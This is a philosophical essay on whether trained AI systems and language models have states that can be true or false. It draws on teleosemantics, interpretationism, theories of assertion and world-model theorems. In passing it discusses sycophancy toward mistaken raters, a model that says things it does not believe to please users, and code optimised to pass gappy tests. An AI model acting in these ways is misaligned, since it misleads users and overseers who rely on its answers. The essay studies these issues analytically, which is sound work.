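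The exception for chosen texts looks weaker. According to Hofweber and colleagues, developers must have selected the training text because it is true, and it isn't enough that it happens to be. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, which one chose for its accuracy and the other because it was free to copy. The same tokens in the same order produce the same parameters, yet only the first company's model would be a candidate for having beliefs. The only difference is what the developers intended, and a thermometer also gets its standard from its designers' intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of how anything comes to be about something cannot rest on designers' intentions, because an intention is already about something. Choosing text for its accuracy can make a false answer a fault in the product, but this doesn't show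 that the model has beliefs, since a misprint is also a fault in a printed encyclopedia, which has none.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that camera images could affect a model's states much as sights and sounds affect human beliefs, though they wonder whether a camera connects a system to the truth or only to how things appear. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) offer a thought experiment that counts against relying on cameras alone. They imagine a model trained to predict the next moment in recordings of everything people see, hear and do. It would connect the word "dog" with barking and fur. But its training target would have the same form as a language model's, with moments of experience in place of tokens, and it would have no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has.

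Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps a robot can carry out. The engineers do not train the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so connecting it to a robot does not change what its internal states are for. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they contrast SayCan with newer vision-language-action models, whose training links images and instructions to movements that achieve a result. Some internal states in these models persist because they help produce the right result.

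The corrections therefore seem to matter more than the camera. If the policy robot lost no points for driving into the door, its camera would not give it a stake in the door.

### Frogs, doorbells and monkeys

All three exceptions rely on the idea that a state's history can give it something to be accurate about. Teleosemantic theories try to explain how by holding that a state represents what it was selected or trained to carry information about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives the usual example of a frog. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies. The same pattern in today's frogs then has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies.

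Philosophers appeal to function to explain how a state can misrepresent something. A thing can fail to perform its function, so a state whose function is to signal cats is in error when someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. A simpler theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't account for this error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the simpler theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so taking the paper for a cat would not count as a mistake.

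Fred Dretske built his version on what he called indication. A doorbell indicates a visitor if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings without one. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the bell would no longer indicate a visitor. Roughly, Dretske held that a state represents a fact if it was recruited both to indicate that fact and to cause a movement. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, pecking turns out to be worthwhile, and the state becomes connected to pecking because of that correlation. The policy robot fits the description quite well, because training connected a pattern of activity to the left turn on the basis of the pattern's correlation with an open door.

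Ruth Millikan's theory focuses instead on the consumer, which is whatever uses the state. Papineau explains the idea in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up and to the snake call by looking down. On this account, a call is true when the response it produces would help the listener survive.

According to Butlin, Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give a feature a function, because both processes preserve features for their effects and so build systems that bring about results reliably. Some such restriction is necessary because a leak in a gas hose may persist by poisoning anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning repairers is not the leak's function. Training a network appears to be learning from feedback, since it preserves combinations of parameters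 that have the right effects and modifies the others.

If this is right, step 2 of the argument against pre-trained models needs further argument. Hearts exist because they helped animals reproduce, but they did so by pumping blood, and pumping is their function. A heart that pumps badly is defective even in somebody with ten children. Likewise, a state in the navigation model may have lowered the loss by matching the angle between two stars. Matching that angle is then its function, and the state is defective if it gets the angle wrong, even when the model happens to predict the next token correctly. Training kept the representation of a motionless Earth for reasons other than accuracy, so on both views its falsity is not a defect. The views differ on states that lowered the loss by being accurate.

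### The fact, the rater's opinion or the reward

Frogs snap at small dark moving pellets as well as at flies. In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always occurred together, so selection for detecting any one of them also favored detecting the others. A frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented it if the internal state that triggers the snap represents flies or food, but not if that state represents small dark moving things.

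Dretske saw the same difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria toward magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held above the bacteria will draw them upward and kill them. The tiny magnets have then malfunctioned if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

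The problem is acute for trained systems. Suppose a chatbot's raters always miss a bug in a program, and the chatbot gives the answer they approve of, which is that the program works. Suppose also that some internal state leads it to give this answer. That state is false if it represents the fact about the program, but true if it represents what the raters think or the approval that will follow.

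Of these readings, reward is the easiest to rule out for most states. Every useful state in the policy robot led to points, so "points are coming" cannot explain why training connected one state to left turns and another to right turns. A reading about the door can explain this. States such as the value estimate in Q-learning are an exception, because the learning rule corrects them against reward.

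It is harder to decide whether a state represents a fact or the cue that indicates it. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the fact itself if it can go on learning new ways of detecting it. A robot that could learn to recognise an open door from the draught, the click of the latch or a colleague's message would have no fixed list of cues for its state to represent, and those cues would have only the open door in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when a creature dies, so the list is eventually fixed. A frozen network's list is also fixed, because its learning stopped on a known date.

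Millikan's theory does better with the robot. Left turns succeeded because the door was open, and no parcel ever got through when there was a bright strip but no open door, so the robot's state should represent the door. The theory's implication for the chatbot is less welcome. Answers succeeded in fine-tuning because a rater approved of them, whether or not the program worked.

A version of this problem arises in pre-training, where a model's internal states might represent patterns in language rather than the world. Abdou and colleagues found that several language models' internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding from this that the models represent colours. The states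 might match patterns in how people use colour words, and resemble the colours only because those patterns do. Such matches are also very easy to find. Williams argues that a match counts as representation only if the system exploits it and it explains the system's success at a task.

### Two conditions for a language model

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in 2026, sets two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must have an appropriate causal or informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

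They think a text-only model can easily meet the informational condition, even though its only information about uranium comes from other people's writing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

The selection condition is the difficult one, and to meet it Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its predictions are judged against text. Its ultimate functions are the further tasks it accomplishes by predicting tokens, such as answering a factual question correctly. Fine-tuning can supply such a function when the instructions to raters include truthfulness. States that carry information about the world then survive because they lead to accurate answers. The model may still make many mistakes, but on this account a false answer counts as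 a failure. The two limit their claim to subjects where fine-tuning stressed accuracy.

They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a network with limited capacity can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising phrasings. This is most plausible for game records, where strict rules tie each move to the state of the board, whereas ordinary text is much less constrained.

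*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says that a defender of this position has to show that language models have functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representations of those things help to fulfil those functions. A general reward for truthfulness may not single out uranium, for example. Some state of the model would have to persist because of the information it carried about uranium in particular, and a developer's use of RLHF does not by itself establish that.

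Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models know anything or have any conception of truth. If their argument works, part of the function of some of a model's states is to be accurate, but a state can have that function without being a belief, as states of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex do. They add, on the Brains Blog, that a model with such a strange history might represent features of the world that match no human concept. It would then be hard to say which fact a given state misrepresented.

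### Facts or people's beliefs

The strongest challenge to this position accepts teleosemantics and uses it against the position. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models' selection histories lead them to represent things other than the world. According to the paper, the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then shifts representation toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. The paper also argues that a system can understand things without its states being directed at the world, so it does not treat this conclusion as disastrous.

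Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, holds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model gets its connection to the world from its raters. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), truths about the world reach language models only through the people who supply training data and feedback, and those people can easily distort those truths.

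Raters always approve answers that match their opinions, even when those opinions are wrong. So if the raters made any mistakes, their opinions are a better explanation than the facts of why training kept the states it did.

A parent who teaches a child the word "dog" also corrects the child according to the parent's own beliefs, and would wrongly correct a child who had recognised a very odd dog. Nobody concludes from this that the child's concept is about the parent's opinions. The comparison has limits, because the child also meets dogs and may one day correct the parent, while a text-only model has only other people's reports. Still, the example shows that feedback can depend on someone's beliefs without the learner's states being about those beliefs.

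A better reply starts from the informational condition, which says that a state can have the function of carrying information about the raters' opinions, as distinct from the facts, only if it carried such information. It could have done so only where the raters' mistakes form a pattern, as with the hundred programs. So whether fine-tuning redirects a model toward people's beliefs would vary by subject.

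Some feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers also reward language models for code that passes automatic tests and for proofs that a checking program accepts. A test suite can have gaps, so a state might come to represent "passes these tests" rather than the intended "works". Even then, whether the code passes doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it works.

### Goals, functions and accuracy

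Reinforcement learning might seem to bring a system closer to having beliefs, because it makes the system more like an agent. Butlin argues that supervised learning gives functions to a system's parts, while reinforcement learning also gives the whole system goals. Only reinforcement learning retains outputs based on what they contribute to reward over a whole run.

Butlin tests this with a mimic. Suppose engineers record every turn the policy robot makes and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy them. The copy would move around the building in the same way, but he denies that it is an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the fact that one turn makes a later reward possible. He says the same of language models that have only been pre-trained. In use, each token they produce becomes part of their next input, but during training their outputs had no such effect.

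A system's goal in this sense is reward, and having that goal does not make the system answer to truth. Butlin says explicitly that he is not offering a theory of representation. AlexNet has no goals on his account, but training preserved a pattern of activity in it because that pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. The pattern is a better candidate for being accurate about something than many states in a successful agent are.

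In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski argues that a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect accurately. On this account, although a map and its territory carry information about each other, the map is about the territory and not the other way round because the map-maker changes the map to fit the land. The account also allows a map to be wrong throughout. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is entirely wrong but still about those surroundings.

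On this view the robot's transition model has meaning because training adjusts it to fit what happens next, while a turn that training selected only for its reward has none. Demski sees that this creates a problem for statements too. If an agent chooses everything it says for the consequences, it seems never to optimise for accuracy, so its statements would mean nothing. He doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks an agent with other aims can still make accuracy a dependable subgoal in particular circumstances, as people often do, though he would like a more detailed account of how. He also distinguishes trying to represent information accurately from trying to produce a belief in the audience, which can be manipulative. Fine-tuning on raters' approval could encourage either aim.

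### The parallel with evolution

Human beliefs answer to truth, even though natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants. According to the "fitness-beats-truth" theorem, selection even favours perceptions tuned to payoffs over accurate ones under certain assumptions. If a process that selects for reproduction can still produce beliefs that answer to truth, it is hard to see why a process that selects for reward or low loss could not.

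The parallel counts against the claim that a state's only standard must be the quantity that selection or training improved. It also weakens the inference that a false but useful state is not defective. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a needless escape does them little harm, while missing a real predator may kill them. Coelho Mollo and Millière still count these false alarms as misrepresentations, even though the animal's overall strategy is good.

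Human evolution shows that creatures selected for something other than truth can still be subject to a truth norm, but it doesn't show where the norm comes from. This makes it less useful for showing that trained systems do have beliefs. Bacteria and oak trees also descend from ancestors that reproduced, and few people credit them with beliefs. Mann (2021) discusses a similar objection to teleosemantics, pressed by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, that selection can make a simple mind target something without giving it any content that could be true or false. A frog's state might be aimed at flies without being the thought that there is a fly.

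Training also differs from evolution in how much specific information it supplies. Natural selection gave people senses, memory and an ability to learn, which they use throughout their lives to form and revise beliefs, such as the belief that a bakery is shut on Mondays. Training puts much of a model's information directly into its parameters, which engineers then freeze. A frozen model comes closest to learning from evidence when it uses its prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a few worked examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of accuracy, which lapses when the conversation ends.

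The source of the feedback also differs. A frog that swallows pellets goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes about them, while a mistaken rater rewards a chatbot for agreeing. The comparison with evolution is therefore closer for the policy robot, which has to get through a real door, than for a language model that learns from approval.

### Systems without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would walk to Davidson's house and talk about philosophy. But nothing selected or trained his brain states to carry information, so on a strict teleosemantic theory they represent nothing and he has no beliefs, a conclusion many people find absurd. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), it is unclear why a system with the right internal organisation should lack content merely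 because it lacks the right past.

The computing version is less fanciful in one respect, since parameters are only numbers and a random number generator could in principle produce a file identical to that of a trained chatbot. The two networks would give the same answers, but on a history-based view a false answer would be an error only if it came from the trained one. An investigator could tell the networks apart only by consulting the training records.

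Some philosophers accept the result. Butlin, for example, thinks a Swampman would not immediately be an agent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Shea's theory in response, because that theory relaxes the requirement of an evolutionary past. If learning from feedback can confer functions, a Swampman could begin to acquire them once his actions had results he could learn from. The random file could not acquire functions this way while its parameters stayed frozen.

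*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that an AI system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do, and not at all from its history. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever it was trained on. The function of each part is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if no engineer knows how the part works. For example, the Romans made concrete to withstand seawater without knowing that certain minerals in it formed plates that resisted cracking. On this account, forming those plates was still the minerals' function. The proposal suits researchers who study the insides of models, since they mostly want to explain how well a system does its present job.

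This view treats the random file and the trained one alike, as long as people use them the same way. But it also makes the standard of truth depend on the user. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and a novelist uses an identical copy to invent plausible quack remedies. The same state could lead both copies to recommend the same useless herb, but that state would be in error only in the clinic's copy.

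## Philosophical arguments from behaviour, meaning and responsibility

Some philosophers define belief by what a system does, not by how it came to do it, so they would attribute the same beliefs to a trained chatbot and its randomly generated double. Others set belief aside and ask whether a system's sentences can be true because of the language they are in, or whether the system can take responsibility for what it says.

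### Belief as a pattern in conduct

Interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, provided the behaviour is complex enough. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, on this view, the system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Dispositionalism, a related view, holds that believing something is being disposed to act as if it were true. Neither view requires a separate store of statements. Turning left gets the policy robot's parcel delivered only if the left door is open. If delivering parcels is its goal, the robot believes that the door is open when it turns left, and that belief is false when someone has shut the door and leaned a lamp against it.

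Whether the robot has made a mistake depends on its goal. If its goal is to move toward bright strips, its belief that there is a bright strip on the left is true, and it has made no mistake. Similarly, the chatbot that passes a faulty program may want to inform its raters and be mistaken, or it may want their approval and be right about how to get it. Interpretationism makes training history irrelevant, but whether the system follows the facts or the signal still depends on which goal better explains its behaviour. Changing the facts and the raters' opinion separately would help to determine this.

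Davidson set a higher standard for belief than Dennett did. He thought that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief might be mistaken, and that only creatures who interpret one another's speech understand this. So he would deny that the policy robot has beliefs, whereas Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat as a very simple case of belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents provide the best evidence for interpretationism about language models. These agents break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. We would naturally say that such an agent believes a function is broken and wants to fix it. But the user sets the goal, and the agent may start each session with no memory of the last one. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious difficulty, because if a small change of wording makes a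 model contradict itself, no single set of beliefs explains what it does.

They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. On the second reply, the model can still have beliefs, but its statements are a poor guide to them.

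The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests a different objection. She argues that people have a belief only if they ought to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A frozen model cannot change its parameters, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it can still change its mind within a conversation when a user supplies new information. If they are right, Helton's argument allows for beliefs that are active during a conversation, but not for beliefs stored in the parameters.

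### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour and answers by looking up the conversation so far. Engineers could in principle do the same for the policy robot by listing the turn it makes for every possible camera image and building a second robot that uses the list. The second robot would have all the same dispositions as the original. If behaviour is enough for belief, it would also have the same beliefs, even though it only looks up each turn.

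Defenders of interpretationism often reply that nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real machine that converses well must therefore use a cleverer method. This is a good reason to take behaviour as evidence of belief, but a weaker defence of the claim that behaviour is all there is to belief, since a definition should also be right about imaginary cases.

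List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that if we need to treat a system as an agent to explain it, that is evidence that it really is one. This need is not what makes the system an agent. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. On List's view, we should not treat a system as an agent when a simpler explanation works as well. A chess computer's designers can describe it as wanting to win, but they can also describe it as a rule that takes each position to the next, so List would not credit it with choices.

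List also requires that a system's beliefs and goals make a difference to its actions. Without the belief or goal, the system would not have acted as it did, and with it, the system would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. These conditions resemble Nozick's, but his connect a fact to a belief, while List's connect a belief or goal to an action. If an action met both sets of conditions, it would depend on a belief that depended on the fact. The table robot fails List's requirement because the only thing in it that links the image to the turn is the row for that image.

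Critics similarly say that real language models have memorised answers and apply shallow rules to anything new. Goldstein and Levinstein reply with an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. At first the network memorised the sums, so it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that also worked well on new sums, and it then lost the memorised answers. An interpretationist can therefore tell the memorising network from the later one by how they behave on sums outside the training set. The difficult case for interpretationists is a lookup table that covers every possible input, and no real network is such a table.

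### True sentences without a believer

A sentence might be true or false even if the system that produced it believes nothing, because the words already have meanings in a public language. Jumbly Grindrod defends this position in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model internal states that are about the world, but thinks the model's sentences can still be meaningful.

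One version of the argument adapts Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the thing named and can add to what the community knows about it, from consumers, who pick up the name from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet people still say true and false things about him. On Grindrod's view, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It depends entirely on people who have met the things it mentions, but its sentences are still about those things. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice, a condition Grindrod leaves out.

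Grindrod's other version relies on Ruth Millikan's account of language, in which a word has meaning because people have kept reproducing it for a purpose that serves both speaker and hearer. This history belongs to the word, not to whoever utters it. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not reproduced any words, but a language model outputs a word because of how people used it before, so the word keeps its meaning.

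Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that words mean nothing on a given occasion unless the speaker has suitable intentions. They imagine that Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she means a baseball bat. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point is general, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

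The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that this concept leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. If they are right, a chatbot's outputs mean nothing and are neither true nor false. People can still learn from these outputs, because readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats will think of the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and probably true.

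The claim about the vector is true only of the first step of processing. As *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* points out, current models represent "bank" differently in text about rivers than in text about money. If a representation specific to the animal makes a model output "bat", the connection looks much like the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye find in Sita.

A fallback argument is that a language model's vectors could stand for many different things. On this view, a model would learn exactly the same parameters from a community whose texts looked just like English but meant something very different. Such a community is hard to imagine, however, because what people write depends partly on what is true. If "bat" meant "teapot", people would not so often write that bats come out at dusk. The worry about vectors also applies to patterns of brain activity, so it is not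 specific to language models.

Sita's case suggests that a speaker's intention can overrule the audience's interpretation, but not that a sentence has no meaning when there is no intention behind it. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which meaning an ambiguous word had.

### Going and having a look

A system might produce true sentences without taking part in the human practice of caring about truth and checking it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares a person, Bob, with a simple question-answering program called BOT. Both answer correctly that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If someone doubts his answer, Bob can look at a map, ask somebody who knows or argue the matter. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan concludes that it cannot fully take part in what he calls the human language game of truth,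 borrowing Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for an activity that gives words their use.

On Shanahan's account, fine-tuning alone changes little. The model now predicts which likely words its users and raters would approve of, instead of which words are likely to come next. Both are questions about words rather than about the world, even when a user asks about a country such as Burundi.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his earlier argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate without caveats. He rejects the view, which many readers attributed to him, that a machine that predicts tokens cannot have beliefs. He suggests that the word originally belongs to situations like one in which someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks in and reports back. A language model on its own is far from this situation. A chatbot is a little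 closer, and cameras, web access, the ability to run code and a robot body each bring a system closer still.

By this measure, a coding agent that runs a program to find out whether it works is a much better candidate than BOT, at least where code is concerned. The criterion depends on what a system can find out and whether it then changes what it says, not on its training history. A frozen system can do both within a session. The policy robot is harder to place because it continually observes the door but cannot say anything about it or settle a disagreement over it.

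### Adjusting to norms and owning them

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes assertion as a commitment. A woman who tells a friend that the train leaves at three lets him plan on it, and he may ask how she knows. If there is no such train, she has to take the claim back. People in a conversation keep track of what each is committed to and entitled to say, much as players keep score.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* extends this approach to RLHF. Under the paper's consensus theory, truth for a conversational model depends on the model's exchanges with people. Human preferences, and the reward model trained on them, determine which sentences are correct, and negative feedback works as a sanction. This leaves almost no difference between answering to truth and answering to a training signal.

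The ten faulty programs whose bug every rater missed are a problem for the theory. If the raters' preferences determine what is correct, then "the program works" was the correct answer, and the customer whose data the program later deletes has not discovered a mistake. Brandom himself warned against reducing what is correct to what people do. A consensus theorist could appeal instead to what people would agree on after further checking, but the reward model learned a different standard, which was what the raters preferred at the time.

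Leighton's version of the approach, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the facts a larger role. A claim is about the world if people use it within a practice that requires them to withdraw it when observations, instruments or failed plans count against it. On this view, a chatbot's claim about a train can be wrong because a passenger can stand on the platform at a quarter past three and see that no train has come.

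Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible agents. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its behaviour to the norms of a practice. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that those norms apply to it, treats its claims as its own commitments and can answer for them. Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user corrects it. The chatbot apologises and changes its answer to Canberra, but it may say Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton takes this as a sign that the chatbot adjusts to norms without treating its claims as its own commitments. Its sentences can serve as claims in a discussion, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use it.

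Leighton holds that a model cannot close the gap by producing more text about its own reasoning. It may reason its way to one conclusion today and the opposite tomorrow, with no pressure to reconcile them. Retrieving its old answers from memory helps only if the model treats them as commitments it must defend or withdraw.

This may be a difference of degree, although Leighton claims it is one of kind. People with severe amnesia also forget yesterday's corrections, yet others can expect them to stand by what they said a minute ago. Engineers could also build a system that records its claims, checks them for conflicts and publicly withdraws any it finds to be false. Its behaviour would meet most of Leighton's conditions. Anyone who still denied that it owned its claims would have to rely on its lack of self-awareness, which is much harder to test than behaviour.

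### Assertion without belief

Even for people, proper assertion doesn't always require belief. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a teacher called Stella who believes, on religious grounds, that evolution never happened. Stella knows that the scientific evidence is overwhelming and thinks her pupils should learn what it supports, so she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, but she seems to have done nothing wrong. Lackey calls such statements selfless assertions. She concludes that speakers should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they make it partly for that reason.

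Stella's case removes one argument against chatbots, namely that they cannot properly assert anything they don't believe. It does not show that something with no beliefs at all can make assertions, because Stella has many beliefs about the evidence and her duties, and she could defend the lesson if a parent complained. One can also see her as speaking for the school, much as a chatbot might speak for the company that runs it.

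Lackey's second condition is the more useful here. If the fossils had supported the opposite conclusion, Stella would have taught something else. A chatbot has something in common with her if its answer would also have changed with the evidence, but not if it repeats the textbook whatever the evidence, even when the textbook is right.

### The charge of bullshit

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024) that the word "hallucination" is misleading. It suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces both its true and its false statements. They prefer to call a chatbot's answers, including the correct ones, "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In Frankfurt's account, a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't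 care whether what he says is true.

The difficulty with calling a chatbot indifferent to truth is that indifference is an attitude. Frankfurt's bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas a thermometer has no attitude to the weather at all. If a chatbot has no beliefs or aims, it seems no more indifferent to truth than a thermometer is to the weather. If it does have them, we cannot assume that truth is not one of its aims.

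Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, and they are confident that chatbots produce at least this kind. But tree rings also lack any concern for truth. Chatbots differ from tree rings because they produce sentences that look like sincere answers, so the charge of bullshit is partly about how the output looks.

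Another reply attributes the indifference to people. A company that sells a text generator as a source of facts without checking whether it is one may be indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, and so may a student who hands in its output unread. The chatbot would then be a tool for producing bullshit, and the blame would fall on these people, who are able to care about truth.

A third option is to define indifference by behaviour. A system's statements are indifferent to truth if they are not truth-responsive, or if they do not depend on the system's own estimate of the facts. This definition does not require the system to have attitudes, and researchers have built a numerical "bullshit index" on a similar idea. But it means that the charge of indifference has to be tested separately for each subject. A coding agent that reports a failed test is not indifferent to whether that test failed,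 although it may be indifferent to the truth about many other things.

### Which kind of answerability each account supports

These accounts seem to conflict more than they do, because they often concern different senses of answering to truth.

| Account | Can its outputs be true or false? | Are its internal states at fault if false? | Is the system itself accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Yes, if it makes statements | Yes, if beliefs best explain its conduct | Not from this alone |
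| Meaning from public language | Yes | Need not be | No |
| Meaning from speakers' intentions | No, for current language models | At most for errors about tokens | No |
| Shanahan's practice of finding out | Left open | More plausibly as it gains ways to check | Only if it can take a full part |
| Consensus theory | Yes, by the standard of human preference | Need not be | It receives sanctions, which may not be enough |
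| Assertion as commitment | Yes, where people can challenge and correct them | Need not be | Only if it owns its claims |
| Selfless assertion | Yes | Not for lacking the belief asserted | Yes for Stella, unclear for a chatbot |
| The bullshit charge | Yes | No, if it has no beliefs | Perhaps only its makers and users are |

Of these accounts, only interpretationism treats a system's internal condition as faulty for being false without appealing to training, design or use. It relies on the idea of belief rather than function, but it still doesn't make the system accountable. List argues that great apes plausibly make free choices based on beliefs and goals but largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. An ape that looks for fruit in the wrong tree is mistaken about where the fruit is, but it has no duty to anyone to correct the mistake.

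## Theorems on what successful policies must encode

Philosophers disagree about whether the policy robot's internal states could count as beliefs. Mathematicians can study the narrower question of whether a policy could succeed at many different tasks while carrying no information about how its surroundings work.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that robots could do a lot without stored descriptions of the world. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots built from parallel "activity producers", each of which linked perception directly to action. The robots moved around ordinary offices unsupervised. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks later noted that critics often took the paper to advocate no representation at all. He also described the objective model that traditional AI expected a robot to have, with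 a separate, tracked entry for each thing in the world. The file robot has something like that model, but a robot without one, such as the policy robot, might still encode a good deal about the office in the way it acts.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is usually summarized as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the proof establishes much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same situation with the same action. Conant and Ashby count that list of responses as the model. Because the list could contain the same action for every situation, a robot that always turned left would count as a model of the building it moves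 through.

### Reading a world model from a policy's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input, as the policy robot receives a destination. Its environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can always get from any situation to any other and can see everything relevant. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next situation. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

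The simplest goals are to reach some situation now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together and can include alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might have to do the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest chain, which is three for the cleaning robot. An agent with a failure rate of δ must achieve every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

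The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. Suppose that pressing the wall button opens the left door with probability 0.7, and that the door then shuts itself. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot the following goal:

- turn left first, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most r times, or
- turn right first, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than r times.

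The first turn commits the robot to one option. If r is 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most 6 times, so a perfect robot turns right. If r is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is 62%, so the robot turns left. A perfect robot would switch between r = 6 and r = 7 only if the door's probability of opening on each press were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

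The investigator only needs to see the robot's first turn for each value of r and doesn't have to watch it press anything. Repeating the procedure for every situation, action and outcome gives a complete world model. The method works regardless of what is inside the robot or how engineers trained it.

An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, which makes the estimate less accurate. Where P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

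|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ is 0, and 0.1 if δ is 0.5. So even a robot that succeeds only half as often as it could must encode the probability fairly accurately. If it could manage goals of depth 10,001, the error would be at most about 0.02 even with a δ of 0.9. For nearly perfect agents, the bound is looser than necessary, because their error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

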